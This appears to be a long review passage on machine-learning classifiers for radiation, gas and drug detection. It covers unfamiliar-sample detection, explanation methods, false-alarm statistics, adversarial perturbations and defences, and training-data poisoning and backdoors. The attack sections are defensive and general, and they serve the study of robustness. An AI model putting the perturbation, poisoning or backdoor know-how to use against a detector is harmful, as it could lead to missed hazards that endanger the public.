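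|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 0.567 | 0.680 |
| Distance from nearest class | 0.971 | 0.628 |
| Low support vector machine confidence | 0.958 | 0.715 |
| Low random forest confidence | 0.939 | 0.739 |
| Low average confidence of network and support vector machine | 0.952 | 0.768 |

For two of the five organisms, the network was more confident about the unfamiliar samples than the familiar ones. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, did not solve this. The energy score uses the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards, but it did not solve the problem either and scored 0.380, worse than guessing.

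Distance did best on the oak diseases but worst on the drifting gas sensors. Siwek and colleagues suggest that drift may move familiar gases away from their class averages, which would make them look new. With only five organisms and six gases, none of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The oak scores may also be too high. Each jar supplied about 22 closely spaced readings, and the data file did not record which jar each reading came from, so the researchers could not rule out data leakage.

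The last row of the table shows an ensemble, which combines several models. Averaging preserved most of the support vector machine's ability to detect unfamiliar diseases, but multiplying the two models' probabilities reduced the score to 0.763 because the overconfident network dominated the result. An ensemble can also require its models to agree. When Siwek and colleagues accepted a label only if three classifiers agreed and each was sufficiently confident, just one of 7,960 accepted labels was wrong, though the familiar classes were easy to distinguish. With only about 3 per cent of the training data and a confidence threshold of 90 per cent, the ensemble accepted no labels.

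### Fewer answers, fewer errors

All of these measures let a system abstain, or withhold an answer and refer the sample to a specialist or laboratory. Abstention lowers the error rate among the remaining answers only if it withholds a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The invented set of 100 identifications used earlier to calculate the expected calibration error also shows the trade-off between the number of answers and their error rate.

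| Rule | Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Withhold answers with 55% confidence | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| Answer only at 95% confidence | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Withholding the least confident answers helps little here, because the model was right more often at 55 per cent confidence than at 75.

If ten samples of an unfamiliar substance are added and all receive 95 per cent confidence, the strictest rule gives 60 answers, of which 15 are wrong. Its error rate rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Raising the confidence threshold further would mostly remove correct answers.

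A separate test for unfamiliar samples can restore much of the lost accuracy. In the oak experiment, the distance test flagged 87.3 per cent of unfamiliar samples and 5 per cent of familiar ones. When a second, small network had to agree before a sample was flagged, these figures fell to 66.8 and 0.8 per cent. Of the 60 answers above, the distance test alone would leave about 49, of which 12 per cent would be wrong. The two tests together would leave about 53, of which 16 per cent would be wrong. The combined rule would suit a laboratory with little spare capacity, but the distance test alone would be safer where a wrong name could lead to the wrong treatment.

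Referred samples can also improve the system. Siwek and colleagues simulated a process that collected flagged samples and, once it had 20, retrained the classifiers with those samples as a new class. The classifiers were retrained in 19 of 25 simulations and then recognised 98.2 per cent of new samples from the withheld organism. In the other six, too few samples were flagged. No human checked the samples in the simulations, although the researchers propose that an expert could label them. In hazard monitoring, that check would stop the system from adding a collection of false alarms as a new substance.

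### New drugs and incomplete libraries

A laboratory may not recognise a new substance either. Its mass spectrometers break molecules into charged fragments and sort these by mass, and software usually identifies the compound by matching the result to a reference library. *Nitazenes*, a review of a group of synthetic opioids that became more common on the drug market in 2019, reports that fentanyl test strips do not detect them and that older laboratory methods often miss them. Chemists can work out an unknown structure without a library match, but this is slow and takes expertise.

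Identifying a substance's chemical family may be enough for an initial response. In *Random forest models accurately classify synthetic opioids using high-dimensionality mass spectrometry datasets*, Arasteh, Magana-Zook and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish opioids from other compounds using mass spectra of 245 synthetic opioids and several hundred other chemicals. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was more than 95 per cent accurate. It also correctly classified ten compounds held out of training, five of them opioids.

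Ten correct answers are encouraging but weak evidence. A model with a true error rate of 26 per cent would get all ten right about one time in twenty. The researchers also chose the ten at random from the same collection, so close chemical relatives probably remained in the training data. A new family of opioids would be a harder test. The "non-opioid" category, like Glavin and Madden's non-chlorinated one, cannot represent every other chemical.

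The spectra came from laboratory instruments, although Arasteh and colleagues hope to use the method in the field. Portable instruments are used on dirtier samples and often have lower resolution. The lower resolution may matter less than expected, since the models did as well on ordinary mass spectra as on high-resolution ones. The researchers still regard results from current field instruments as presumptive until a laboratory confirms them.

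### What explanation methods reveal

A specialist who receives a doubtful identification can ask which parts of the spectrum led to it. One widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), divides a model's score among the parts of its input:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the score for spectrum x, φ₀ is a baseline score, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one part of the spectrum. To find the contributions, the program hides different combinations of parts and records how the score changes. Suppose a model scores 1 with peaks A and B hidden, 4 with only A visible, 2 with only B visible, and 7 with both visible. Revealing A adds 3 if B is hidden and 5 if B is visible, so A's contribution is the average, 4. The same calculation gives B a contribution of 2, and 1 + 4 + 2 equals the full score of 7.

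In *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification*, Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues (2023) compared four explanation methods on a network trained on the RADAI city simulations. To hide part of a gamma spectrum, they replaced it with the average background, scaled to the same number of counts, because setting the counts to zero would create a gap that no real spectrum has. For a caesium-137 spectrum, all four methods correctly highlighted the region around 662 keV.

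The explanation methods disagreed about thallium-201, a medical isotope that emits mainly at low energies. SHAP and a related method, LIME, highlighted 60 to 80 keV, where the source produced a signal. The other two methods calculate how sensitive the classifier's score is to small changes in the input or in the network's internal features. One highlighted regions across the spectrum, and the other highlighted only energies below 40 keV, where the source contributed little. An odd explanation can therefore result from a fault in the explanation method rather than in the classifier.

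Comparing the explanations for two candidate answers can be more useful than explaining one. For a spectrum of iodine-131, the network gave iodine 88.5 per cent and barium-133 9.0 per cent. SHAP highlighted the overlapping main peaks for both. Bandstra and colleagues then removed what the two explanations had in common. This showed that the network also relied on the region from 600 to 650 keV, where iodine has a peak and barium does not. A specialist could check for that peak in a longer measurement.

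The same technique produced a sensible-looking and accurate explanation of how the network reached a wrong answer. The network identified a xenon-133 source as thallium-201 with 84.3 per cent confidence. SHAP highlighted 50 to 100 keV, the right region for either isotope. The comparison showed that the network had favoured thallium because there were fewer counts between 90 and 100 keV than expected for xenon, probably because shielding had changed the spectrum.

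Explanations can also show that a model reached its answer for a bad reason. Emmons and colleagues found that their models reported yttrium-93 in a sample where analysts had not detected it. The models had inferred it from strontium-91, zirconium-97 and sodium-24, which often accompanied yttrium in the training data. The models also used zirconium-97 to identify niobium-97, but this is reasonable because zirconium-97 decays into niobium-97, which rarely occurs alone. A specialist needs to know the physics to tell these cases apart.

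Emmons and colleagues point out that SHAP does not use the correct answer. In the invented example of iodine mistaken for barium, it would probably highlight the region around 360 keV, where a specialist would expect barium's main peak. Detecting that mistake requires a separate test for unfamiliar materials. In *Encoding PGAA Spectra as Images for Material Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mahynski, Sheen and colleagues (2025) propose using both maps that show which parts of a spectrum influenced the answer and a test for materials absent from the training data.

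## Inputs designed to mislead a classifier

Unfamiliar substances mislead a classifier by accident, but someone can also mislead it deliberately. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns. In *Research Directions on AI and Nuclear*, Cancila, Daniel and colleagues (2024) at the French atomic energy commission (CEA) give the best-known example of a perturbation. A network that recognises cats in photographs labels them as dogs after pixel changes invisible to the human eye. The researchers argue that anyone who uses AI in critical nuclear systems has to take this weakness into account.

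### What an attacker can reach

A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion, which happens while a model is in use, from poisoning, which usually happens before or during training. For a hazard detector, it also matters whether an attacker can access the recorded data or only the detector's physical surroundings.

| Access | What could change | Main defences |
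|---|---|---|
| Digital data | The spectrum, after the detector has recorded it | Authentication codes, restricted access, a second analysis of the original data |
| Physical scene | The radiation, light or gas that reaches the sensor | Repeat measurements, a different type of instrument, inspection by a person |
| Training set | The examples or their labels | Records of where data came from, checks before training, a protected test set |

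Almost all the published experiments assume that the attacker has digital access. Some also assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, but Cancila and colleagues point out that attacks can succeed when the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Keeping a model's design secret is therefore not enough to protect it.

### Why small changes can add up

Cancila and colleagues trace the weakness to the large number of values in each input. A very simple classifier shows why. It multiplies each channel of a spectrum by a weight and adds up the results:

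score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose there are 1,024 channels, every weight is either +1 or −1, and every channel changes by 0.01. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32. If every change raises the score, it rises by 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.24, which is 32 times as much. With ten channels, the ratio would be about three.

Real networks are more complicated, but experiments on them show the same contrast between chosen and random changes. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) describes tests by Roy and colleagues on neural operators, networks used in place of slow physical simulations. Chosen changes to fewer than 1 per cent of the input values raised the error from about 1.5 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect. The error rose less in models that could only produce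 combinations of a few fixed patterns, because no input could move their output far from those patterns.

If a supplier's test report shows that adding random noise to the test spectra didn't reduce accuracy, the supplier has shown that the classifier tolerates noise, but hasn't tested it against an attacker.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training makes the error small even after the most damaging change that the developers allow:

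min_ω average [ max_{δ ∈ B} L(f_ω(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training spectrum, y its correct label, f_ω the network with parameters ω, and L a measure of its error. δ is the change to the spectrum, and B is the set of changes that count as small. The inner maximization searches B for the change that gives the current network the largest error. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered spectrum, which keeps its original label. The program repeats both steps throughout training because the worst change can differ after each adjustment to the network.

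In a hypothetical example, network A has an average error of 0.1 on unaltered spectra and 2.0 on the worst altered versions, while network B has errors of 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary training would select A. Adversarial training would select B, although B is less accurate on the unaltered spectra that the detector will receive almost every day.

Daniel (2022), in *Incertitudes et robustesse*, a CEA training course, says that the method makes networks more robust but slows training, and that the protection depends on the choice of B. If B is too narrow, the network is not trained on slightly larger changes. If B is so wide that a permitted change can turn a weak barium spectrum into a plausible iodine one, no amount of training will help, because the same spectrum would need two different labels.

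A cheaper alternative adds a penalty for sensitivity:

L + λ × |∇ₓf|

The gradient ∇ₓf measures how fast the network's output changes when the input changes slightly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training a network in this way makes small input changes affect its output less. Cancila and colleagues warn that all these methods tend to reduce performance somewhat. In hazard monitoring, this could mean a constantly lower detection rate for weak sources, whether or not anyone ever attacked the system.

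### Gamma spectra from Caliste-HD

*Application of adversarial learning for identification of radionuclides in gamma-ray spectra* (Chaouai and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest radiation example. Chaouai and colleagues had in mind robots exploring the scene of an accident, where a network has to identify radionuclides from few photons and without much human help. They used Caliste-HD, a detector with a cadmium telluride crystal. Daniel, Meuris and colleagues give the resolution of the Caliste technology as about 1 per cent at 662 keV, which would make the caesium peak roughly 7 keV wide, compared with 43 keV in the sodium iodide detector at the border crossing.

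Chaouai and colleagues trained a convolutional network on simulated spectra and tested it on real detector spectra. They found that small perturbations consistent with counting statistics could mislead a conventional network, and proposed adversarial training as the remedy. Daniel's course describes the same approach to gamma spectra and reports that it improved robustness.

The result is interesting because the perturbations were kept small. In a gamma spectrum, this means that an analyst could mistake the change for the ordinary scatter of radioactive decay, whereas in a photograph it means that a person can't see the change. A specialist looking at the altered spectrum would therefore have little reason to distrust it, and a plausibility check on individual channels would probably pass it.

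The Caliste study is better evidence about deliberate changes to data than about a detector's normal error rate. Cancila and colleagues cite it as an example of perturbations that come from random measurement noise. Such noise can change the classification of a spectrum that was already borderline. But the arithmetic for the simple classifier suggests that noise will hardly ever produce the most harmful pattern, because it would have to push hundreds of channels in the right directions at once.

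### From the data file to the detector

The researchers added their perturbations to recorded spectra. To do the same at a border crossing, an attacker would need access to the data between the detector and the classifier. Someone with that access could replace the whole spectrum, so the first defence is the same authentication code that protects a monitoring network's readings in transit. The code does not protect against an attacker who has altered the detector's software.

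An attacker outside the detector cannot edit channels one by one, because photons of a single energy spread over many channels and a source that adds counts in one part of the spectrum usually adds them elsewhere too. Random decay also changes the exact counts from one measurement to the next, so a pattern worked out for one recorded spectrum cannot be reproduced exactly in another. The digital results are therefore a poor guide to what is physically possible, and their success rates do not measure the chance of defeating an installed detector.

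Physical limits do not guarantee safety, since ordinary changes in the surroundings already cause wrong identifications. Phan and colleagues found that the template fit and the network reacted differently to a slight distortion, which is an argument for running both and sending disagreements to a specialist. A perturbation chosen to mislead the network would not necessarily mislead the fit in the same way. But their comparison dealt with ordinary distortion, so the value of this cross-check against a deliberate attack is still a guess.

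Studies of chemical sensing have found similar vulnerabilities. *Vibrational spectroscopy can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2024) found that every Raman and infrared model it tested was vulnerable, including older statistical methods as well as deep networks, which is a reason not to assume that simpler models are safe. There also appears to be no published field test of adversarial inputs against a working chemical or radiation detector. The size of the risk in the field and the benefit of adversarial training there are unknown.

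The word "adversarial" does not always refer to an attack. *Towards energy-insensitive and robust neutron/gamma classification* (2025) compares methods for telling neutrons from gamma rays by the shape of their electrical pulses. Its "adversarial examples" appear to be especially difficult pulses, since they account for much of the best classifiers' error. The study also simulated electronic noise and the false pulses that a light sensor produces in the dark, and its proposed method performed well under both. These results are useful evidence about difficult measurements, but not about deliberate attempts to cause errors.

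Particle physicists have a test design that would suit hazard detectors better than an arbitrary limit on how much the inputs can change. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) allows only perturbations within the known uncertainty of the measurements. It tests an ordinary classifier on normal and altered data, then retrains it on altered data and tests it on normal data again to see whether the added robustness worsens its performance there. Each altered example stays in the same data split as its original. Otherwise a network could be tested on a near-copy of an example it trained on, the sort of data leakage that spoiled the wind-tunnel results.

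### A guarantee for a gas classifier

Unlike adversarial training, certified defences provide proof, within a stated limit, that a better search would not find a more damaging perturbation. In *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection in Complex Environments*, Sy (2025) tested one such defence, randomised smoothing, on a classifier for 12 volatile organic compounds.

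The method makes many copies of a spectrum, adds different random noise to each, and lets the classifier vote. If the compound with the most votes has a large lead, a small change to the original spectrum cannot overturn the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for any change with a total size below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p_A the winner's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. (Sy's thesis prints σ² in place of σ/2.) The total size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

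If σ is 0.1 and the winner gets 90 per cent of the votes and the runner-up 10, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. Each of Sy's spectra has 229 values. A change of total size R, spread evenly over them, would alter each value by less than 0.01, which is under 1 per cent of the highest peak if the spectrum is scaled to a height of 1. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the classifier less accurate, and Sy's results show this trade-off.

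Sy compared four versions of the classifier on 36 laboratory spectra, six from each of six compounds.

| Version | Training spectra | Votes on altered copies | Errors in 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC-net | 1,377, at many pressures | No | 3 |
| VOC-lite | 12, all at one pressure | No | 30 |
| VOC-plus | 12,000 altered versions of those 12 | No | 18 |
| VOC-certifire | Same as VOC-plus | Yes | 1 |

The altered versions had added noise, a shifted baseline and broader absorption lines, as occur at higher pressure. A summary table in the thesis lists accuracies of 65 per cent for VOC-plus and 94 per cent for VOC-certifire, but the accuracies calculated from these counts are 50 and 97 per cent. Voting made a large difference by either set of figures.

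The 36 spectra were ordinary measurements of single gases in a laboratory cell, so the drop from 18 errors to 1 measures how well the classifier handles a change of pressure. The case for its resistance to attack depends on the mathematical guarantee, whose proof assumes that the copies differ only by Gaussian noise. Sy's voting procedure also shifted baselines and broadened lines, which the proof does not cover. A guaranteed answer can also be wrong. If the classifier assigns high confidence to the wrong compound, or is given one that is not on its list, smoothing makes the mistake more stable.

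### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter a detector's training data can change its behaviour without tampering with the detector itself. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns computer networks, gives NIST's definition of data poisoning as inserting crafted samples to degrade or manipulate a model's behaviour. The definition covers both training data and data that a model consults while running. Some poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which a good test will reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular feature.

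Checking a random sample of the training data is likely to reveal corruption only if it is widespread. Suppose 1 per cent of 50,000 labelled spectra are corrupt and a specialist can recognise a corrupt one. Examining 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only ten of the 50,000 are corrupt, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

Software cannot be relied on to find every backdoor. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) identifies conditions in which two common families of detection methods cannot find a backdoor, and cautions against depending on checks made after training. It recommends the same kind of sensitivity penalty that helps against perturbations, but finds that the penalty unavoidably limits how closely the model can fit its data.

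Controlling where the data come from is therefore more useful than searching for corrupt examples afterwards. An agency can record who measured each spectrum and with which instrument, and sign the files so that later changes can be detected. It can also keep a test set that the people who supply the training data cannot alter. Models that update during use need more care, because they take new training data from sources the agency may not control. The agency can limit the harm from a bad batch of data by holding each update until it passes the protected test and keeping the previous version ready to restore. Both measures work equally well against honest labelling mistakes, so they are easier to justify than a defence that is useful only against an attack.

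## Rare events and the cost of false alarms

Most hours of monitoring involve neither an attack nor a hazard. A vehicle searching a city for a lost radioactive source measures ordinary background radiation almost all the time, and any second of it could produce a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real therefore depends on the base rate, or how often the hazard occurs in the monitored setting, as well as on the quality of the detector.

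### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. Let H mean that a hazard is present during a measurement, and A that the detector raises an alarm. The probability of both together is P(A | H) × P(H), but it is also P(H | A) × P(A). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives

P(H | A) = P(A | H) P(H) / P(A)

An alarm can occur with or without a hazard, so

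P(A) = P(A | H) P(H) + P(A | no H) P(no H)

P(A | H) is the detection rate, the probability of an alarm given a hazard, and P(H) is the base rate, the probability of a hazard. When P(H) is small enough, false alarms far outnumber true ones, even for a good detector.

Suppose 50 vehicles each search a city for 8 hours a day over 30 days, a total of 12,000 hours, and pass one lost source. Each detector checks for a source once a second, which makes 43.2 million checks. If the encounter counts as one check, P(H) is 1 in 43.2 million. A false-alarm rate of one per hour makes P(A | no H) 1 in 3,600. Even if the detectors never miss a source, the probability that an alarm is real, P(H | A), is only 1 in 12,001.

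Counting gives the same answer, because one real alarm is hidden among up to 12,000 false ones. In general,

share of alarms that are real = dN / (dN + fT)

where d is the detection rate, N the number of real encounters, f the false-alarm rate and T the hours of monitoring. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one per eight hours leaves up to 1,500 false alarms, so 1 alarm in 1,501 is real. For half the alarms to be real, each detector could raise only one false alarm in 12,000 hours.

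Even at one false alarm per hour, a detector classifies 3,599 of every 3,600 background readings correctly. False alarms add up because the detector takes so many readings. The same problem affects any system that continuously monitors for something rare, including BioWatch, the American programme that samples city air for biological agents.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 12,000 alarms take 2,000 hours and 1,500 take 250 hours. *Metrics and Methods for Radiation Detection Algorithm Characterization for Nuclear/Radiological Source Search* (Bandstra, Britt and colleagues, 2024), a report from eight US national laboratories and Johns Hopkins University, gives one false alarm per eight hours as a common rule of thumb. Standards for backpack detectors allow one or two per hour. One per eight hours may suit a single vehicle, but 50 vehicles working at the same time would together produce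 a false alarm about every ten minutes, which can overload a control room. According to the report, operations with many detectors may need rates as low as one per week. At one per 168 hours of monitoring, the month's search would produce about 71 false alarms.

The base rate also changes what a confidence score means. A typical version of Bachleda and colleagues' training data consisted of six-second examples, with about 65 background examples for each one containing a source. In the month's search, six of these overlapping examples would capture a vehicle passing the source, so background examples would outnumber source examples by about 7.2 million to one. If a network that is well calibrated on the training mix reports a source with 90 per cent confidence, its odds are nine to one. Correcting for this prior shift multiplies the odds by 65 and divides them by 7.2 million, which leaves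 about one chance in 12,000 that the source is real.

### The RADAI benchmark

Researchers need many encounters with radioactive sources to measure a detection rate, and hiding hundreds of sources around a real city is impractical. Ghawaly, Archer and colleagues (2026) instead built the Radiological Anomaly Detection and Identification (RADAI) city simulations, which they describe in *RADAI*. The simulations include 300 training runs and 300 test runs of about an hour each, all with a sodium iodide detector.

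The simulated streets consist of ten types of block. Seven are based on Gay Street in Knoxville, Tennessee, and the others are a bridge, a park and a tunnel. Ghawaly and colleagues added pedestrians and parked cars, which scatter and absorb photons, and made the vehicle change speed and stop at traffic lights. About a tenth of the runs include rain, modelled on measured episodes. There are 72 combinations of source and shielding, which the scoring system groups under 24 names. Simulating every possible street would have taken too long, so they simulated three blocks at a time and joined the results. This still took about 78 years of processor time.

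RADAI uses source strengths chosen so that standard algorithms would detect about half the sources at one false alarm per eight hours. Every algorithm would find very strong sources and none would find very weak ones, so neither would help rank the algorithms. This makes RADAI useful for comparing algorithms, but its detection rates do not predict how often a real search would succeed.

The test runs are also harder than the training runs, with a moderate distribution shift between them. In the test runs, natural radioactivity in the building materials is 20 per cent higher on average and varies more, the vehicle can travel faster, and some types of block and some of the weaker signals are new. However, according to Berkeley Data Cloud, which hosts the dataset, the simulated detector is ideal, with no gain drift or dead time. Both can cause false alarms on a real vehicle, so the rates measured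 on RADAI may be too optimistic.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Bachleda and colleagues' best network is convolutional and receives several consecutive spectra at once, which lets it use the rise and fall of a signal as the vehicle passes. The program moves forward one spectrum at a time, so a single source or chance fluctuation can set off a series of alarms. It merges alarms less than 20 seconds apart, keeping the one with the highest confidence, so that one disturbance doesn't count as several false alarms. It then discards every alarm below a confidence threshold.

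The network identified more sources than the template method at the loosest false-alarm limit but fewer at the two stricter ones. The table gives detection rates, which also include sources that a method detected but misidentified. It also applies each limit to the month's search.

| Permitted false alarms per detector | Maximum false alarms in 12,000 hours | Detection rate, network | Detection rate, template method |
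|---|---|---|---|
| One per hour | 12,000 | 43.3% | 41.5% |
| One per four hours | 3,000 | 21.0% | 33.5% |
| One per eight hours | 1,500 | 16.2% | 29.8% |

Moving from the first row to the last avoids 10,500 false alarms, but the network loses 63 per cent of its detections and the template method loses 28 per cent. If the month's one source were as faint as those in RADAI, the template method's chance of detecting it in a single pass would fall from 41.5 to 29.8 per cent.

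A search team can recover some of this loss by driving each street more often. If the passes were independent, three at the loosest setting would detect the source 80 per cent of the time, and five at the strictest setting would detect it 83 per cent of the time. In practice they are not fully independent, because a wall that blocks the photons on one pass will probably block them on the next.

The reversal does not seem specific to one network design. Bachleda and colleagues also tested a transformer and a fully connected network, and all three networks lost about half of their correct identifications between the loosest and strictest settings, while the template method lost less than a quarter. All three networks must have given high scores to some stretches of background, so a threshold high enough to remove those false alarms also removed many real sources.

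How the researchers tuned the networks may have contributed. They compared up to 300 versions of each design on 45 training runs set aside for tuning. The strictest setting allows one false alarm per eight hours, or only five or six in the 45 hours of these runs, so the choice of version for that setting depended on a few chance events. A larger tuning set would show whether the networks can do better. Bachleda and colleagues suggest training one model to detect sources and another to name them.

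A better background model can improve detection without allowing more false alarms. Jones and colleagues tested their adaptive template method on an earlier version of RADAI with 21 sources, and at one false alarm per eight hours it outperformed the fixed version and three older algorithms. They also measured how strong a signal each method needed, using

signal-to-noise ratio = s / √(s + b)

where s is the number of photons from the source and b the number from the background. For cobalt-60, at one false alarm per hour, the adaptive method detected half the encounters at a ratio of 3.5, while the fixed version needed 4.6.

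The field tests used the same limit of one false alarm per hour and consisted of eight passes at each of six distances for each of four sources. With only eight passes, even a method that detected the source every time would have a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate that extended down to about 68 per cent. The tests also did not show how the methods would compare in the field at one false alarm per eight hours, the limit at which their ranking on RADAI changed.

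### Right category, right name

RADAI scores also include a classification rate, but Bachleda and colleagues' definition of it does not fit their results. They define it as the share of detected sources that a method classifies correctly, and they give the identification rate as the detection rate multiplied by the classification rate. For the network at the loosest setting, the product is 0.433 × 0.397 = 0.172, but they report an identification rate of 0.295. Elsewhere they divide the classification rate by the detection rate to get 91 per cent, which makes sense only if both rates are shares of all encounters.

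Berkeley Data Cloud's *Source Lists for RADAI Datasets* sorts the 24 source names into four categories: industrial, medical, natural and nuclear. "Classification" most likely means choosing the right category, and "identification" choosing the right name. If so, the network detected 433 of every 1,000 sources, put 397 in the right category and named 295 correctly. The three rates follow this order for every method and setting, as they should if each group of sources is a subset of the one before.

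False alarms are also assigned a category, which affects how far an officer can trust an identification. At the loosest setting, the network falsely reported an industrial source about once every 19 hours, while the template method did so about once every three hours. The template method identified 58 per cent of the real industrial sources and the network 39 per cent, but at any given base rate the odds that an industrial identification was correct were about four times as high for the network.

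This comparison is slightly unfair to the template method because a single threshold covered all four categories. A higher threshold for industrial sources alone would have reduced its false reports of them, perhaps without losing its lead in identifications. An agency that cares more about some categories than others could set a separate threshold for each and divide the permitted false alarms among them.

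### Keeping to a chosen false-alarm rate

The rarer the hazard, the higher the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm. In the month's search, such a detector would be wrong about a few of the 43.2 million seconds, while detectors that found the source but raised a false alarm every hour would be wrong about 12,000.

Researchers usually plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and some reduce this curve to a single number, the area under it. In the laboratories' report, Bandstra and colleagues advise against using this area for search detectors, because most of it comes from false-alarm rates too high to be useful. They also advise against judging detection by the F1 score, which doesn't account for false alarms per hour. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, as in the RADAI scores.

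An agency has to choose its threshold before the search begins, so it needs the false-alarm rate in use to match the rate it planned for. Two methods with identical curves can differ in this respect. One may produce a false alarm every eight hours everywhere, while the other produces one every 50 hours in the suburbs and one every hour in the city centre. If the second method is used in the centre about a tenth of the time, its average is also close to one every eight hours, but the team working there gets eight times as many false alarms as it expected.

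With a statistical method, operators can calculate the alarm threshold in advance. For example, Jones and colleagues use a score, ℓ, for how much a source template improves the fit. If there is no source and the background model is correct, ℓ behaves like the square of a number drawn from a standard bell curve, except that about half its values are zero because the program allows only positive amounts of a source. The chance that ℓ exceeds a threshold t is therefore the chance that a number drawn from the bell curve exceeds √t. With one template and one spectrum a second, a threshold of 11.9 gives about one false alarm per hour, and 15.8 gives about one every eight hours.

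By the same calculation, the threshold of 21.6 in the caesium example gives about one false alarm per week. But a program that compares every spectrum with 21 templates has 21 chances to raise a false alarm each second. If these chances were independent, the same threshold would give about one false alarm every eight hours. A larger library therefore needs a higher threshold, which makes each substance slightly harder to detect.

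The calculation fails when the background model is wrong, as it was for the fixed version that Jones and colleagues moved from Washington to New Mexico. Natural radioactivity that resembles a template also causes problems. They added a penalty that makes the program more likely to attribute radiation to background, which brought the observed false-alarm rate much closer to the intended one but reduced sensitivity to sources that resemble the background. Users can adjust the penalty, so here too they choose between fewer false alarms and fewer misses.

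On RADAI, false alarms in the four categories total 0.98 per hour for Bachleda and colleagues' convolutional network and 0.99 for the template method, so close to the limit of one per hour that someone probably adjusted the thresholds using test-set results. This is a fair way to compare detection rates, but it means RADAI probably does not test whether developers can set a threshold in advance. An agency starting work in a new city would have to do that, because it has no such results.

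*Comparative analysis of automatic radionuclide identification in γ-ray spectrometry* (2025), presented at the ANIMMA conference on nuclear instruments, compared a convolutional network with a statistical method that fits the whole spectrum. The researchers simulated 200,000 spectra for each of three conditions: known signatures, signatures distorted by physical effects, and gain drift. They trained a separate network for each condition and adjusted its threshold, but the statistical method still did better in all three, especially when there were few counts. It also kept its false-positive rate close to the preset level.

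A false positive in that study is a wrong label for part of a single spectrum, so the result does not translate directly into alarms per hour. The design closely resembles that of the study by Phan and colleagues, which also used nine radionuclides and a simulated sodium iodide detector, so the two studies only weakly confirm each other. RADAI is a different kind of test because its background changes from street to street. The network did slightly better there at the loosest setting.

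The statistical method's control of false alarms also depends on its assumptions. When spectra were slightly distorted, Phan and colleagues' template-fitting method produced false identifications of radionuclides about 12 times as often as intended. If a search detector's false-alarm rate rose by the same factor, the month's search would produce about 18,000 false alarms instead of 1,500. An agency should therefore ask a supplier for the average false-alarm rate and how it changes in rain, after gain drift and in an unfamiliar city.

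Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. If a detector runs for T hours without a false alarm, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/T per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per eight hours therefore takes at least 24 hours of background without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one per week takes at least three weeks. RADAI's test runs total about 300 hours, less than two weeks, so they cannot establish a rate as low as one per week.

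### Nuisance alarms from patients and cargo

A second measurement removes many false alarms that are due to chance. In the month's search at one false alarm per eight hours, the template method would produce 1,500 false alarms and have a 29.8 per cent chance of detecting the source. Suppose a longer second measurement confirms 99 per cent of real sources and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. About 15 false alarms would remain, and roughly 1 in 52 confirmed alarms would be real. If a third measurement were equally good, about two-thirds of the alarms that passed it would be real.

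These gains depend on the errors being independent. Repeated measurements will confirm an alarm caused by a patient who has recently received a medical isotope, or by naturally radioactive cargo, because the radiation is real. The IAEA calls these innocent alarms, and US agencies usually call them nuisance alarms.

Topcoder's *Detecting Radiological Threats in Urban Areas*, the brief for an earlier urban search competition, mentions patients as a complication for search teams. Correctly identifying the isotope helps an officer recognize that a medical explanation is plausible, but someone still has to confirm that the source is a patient. A stricter threshold would prevent some of the alarms patients cause, but the detector would also miss other sources of similar strength.

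Whether a nuisance alarm counts as a false alarm depends on who is searching. Bandstra and colleagues explain that small teams of experts often want to know about every source that is not background. In longer operations run by people with other duties, the algorithm should raise an alarm only for sources of concern, so an alarm triggered by a patient counts as false. A supplier can make the same detector look better or worse by choosing between these definitions.

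RADAI uses the first definition. It includes medical and natural sources, and an alarm near one of them counts as a successful detection. A team whose detector met the limit of one false alarm per eight hours on RADAI would therefore also have to deal with nuisance alarms. If each vehicle in the month's search passed a detectable patient once every 20 hours, there would be 600 nuisance alarms on top of the 1,500 false ones.

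At ports, most nuisance alarms come from cargo. Lorries and containers pass through radiation portal monitors, which are large fixed detectors on either side of the lane. Some consumer goods contain enough natural radioactivity to set off these detectors. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that customs officers must then do a second scan to rule out a threat before the vehicle or container can leave.

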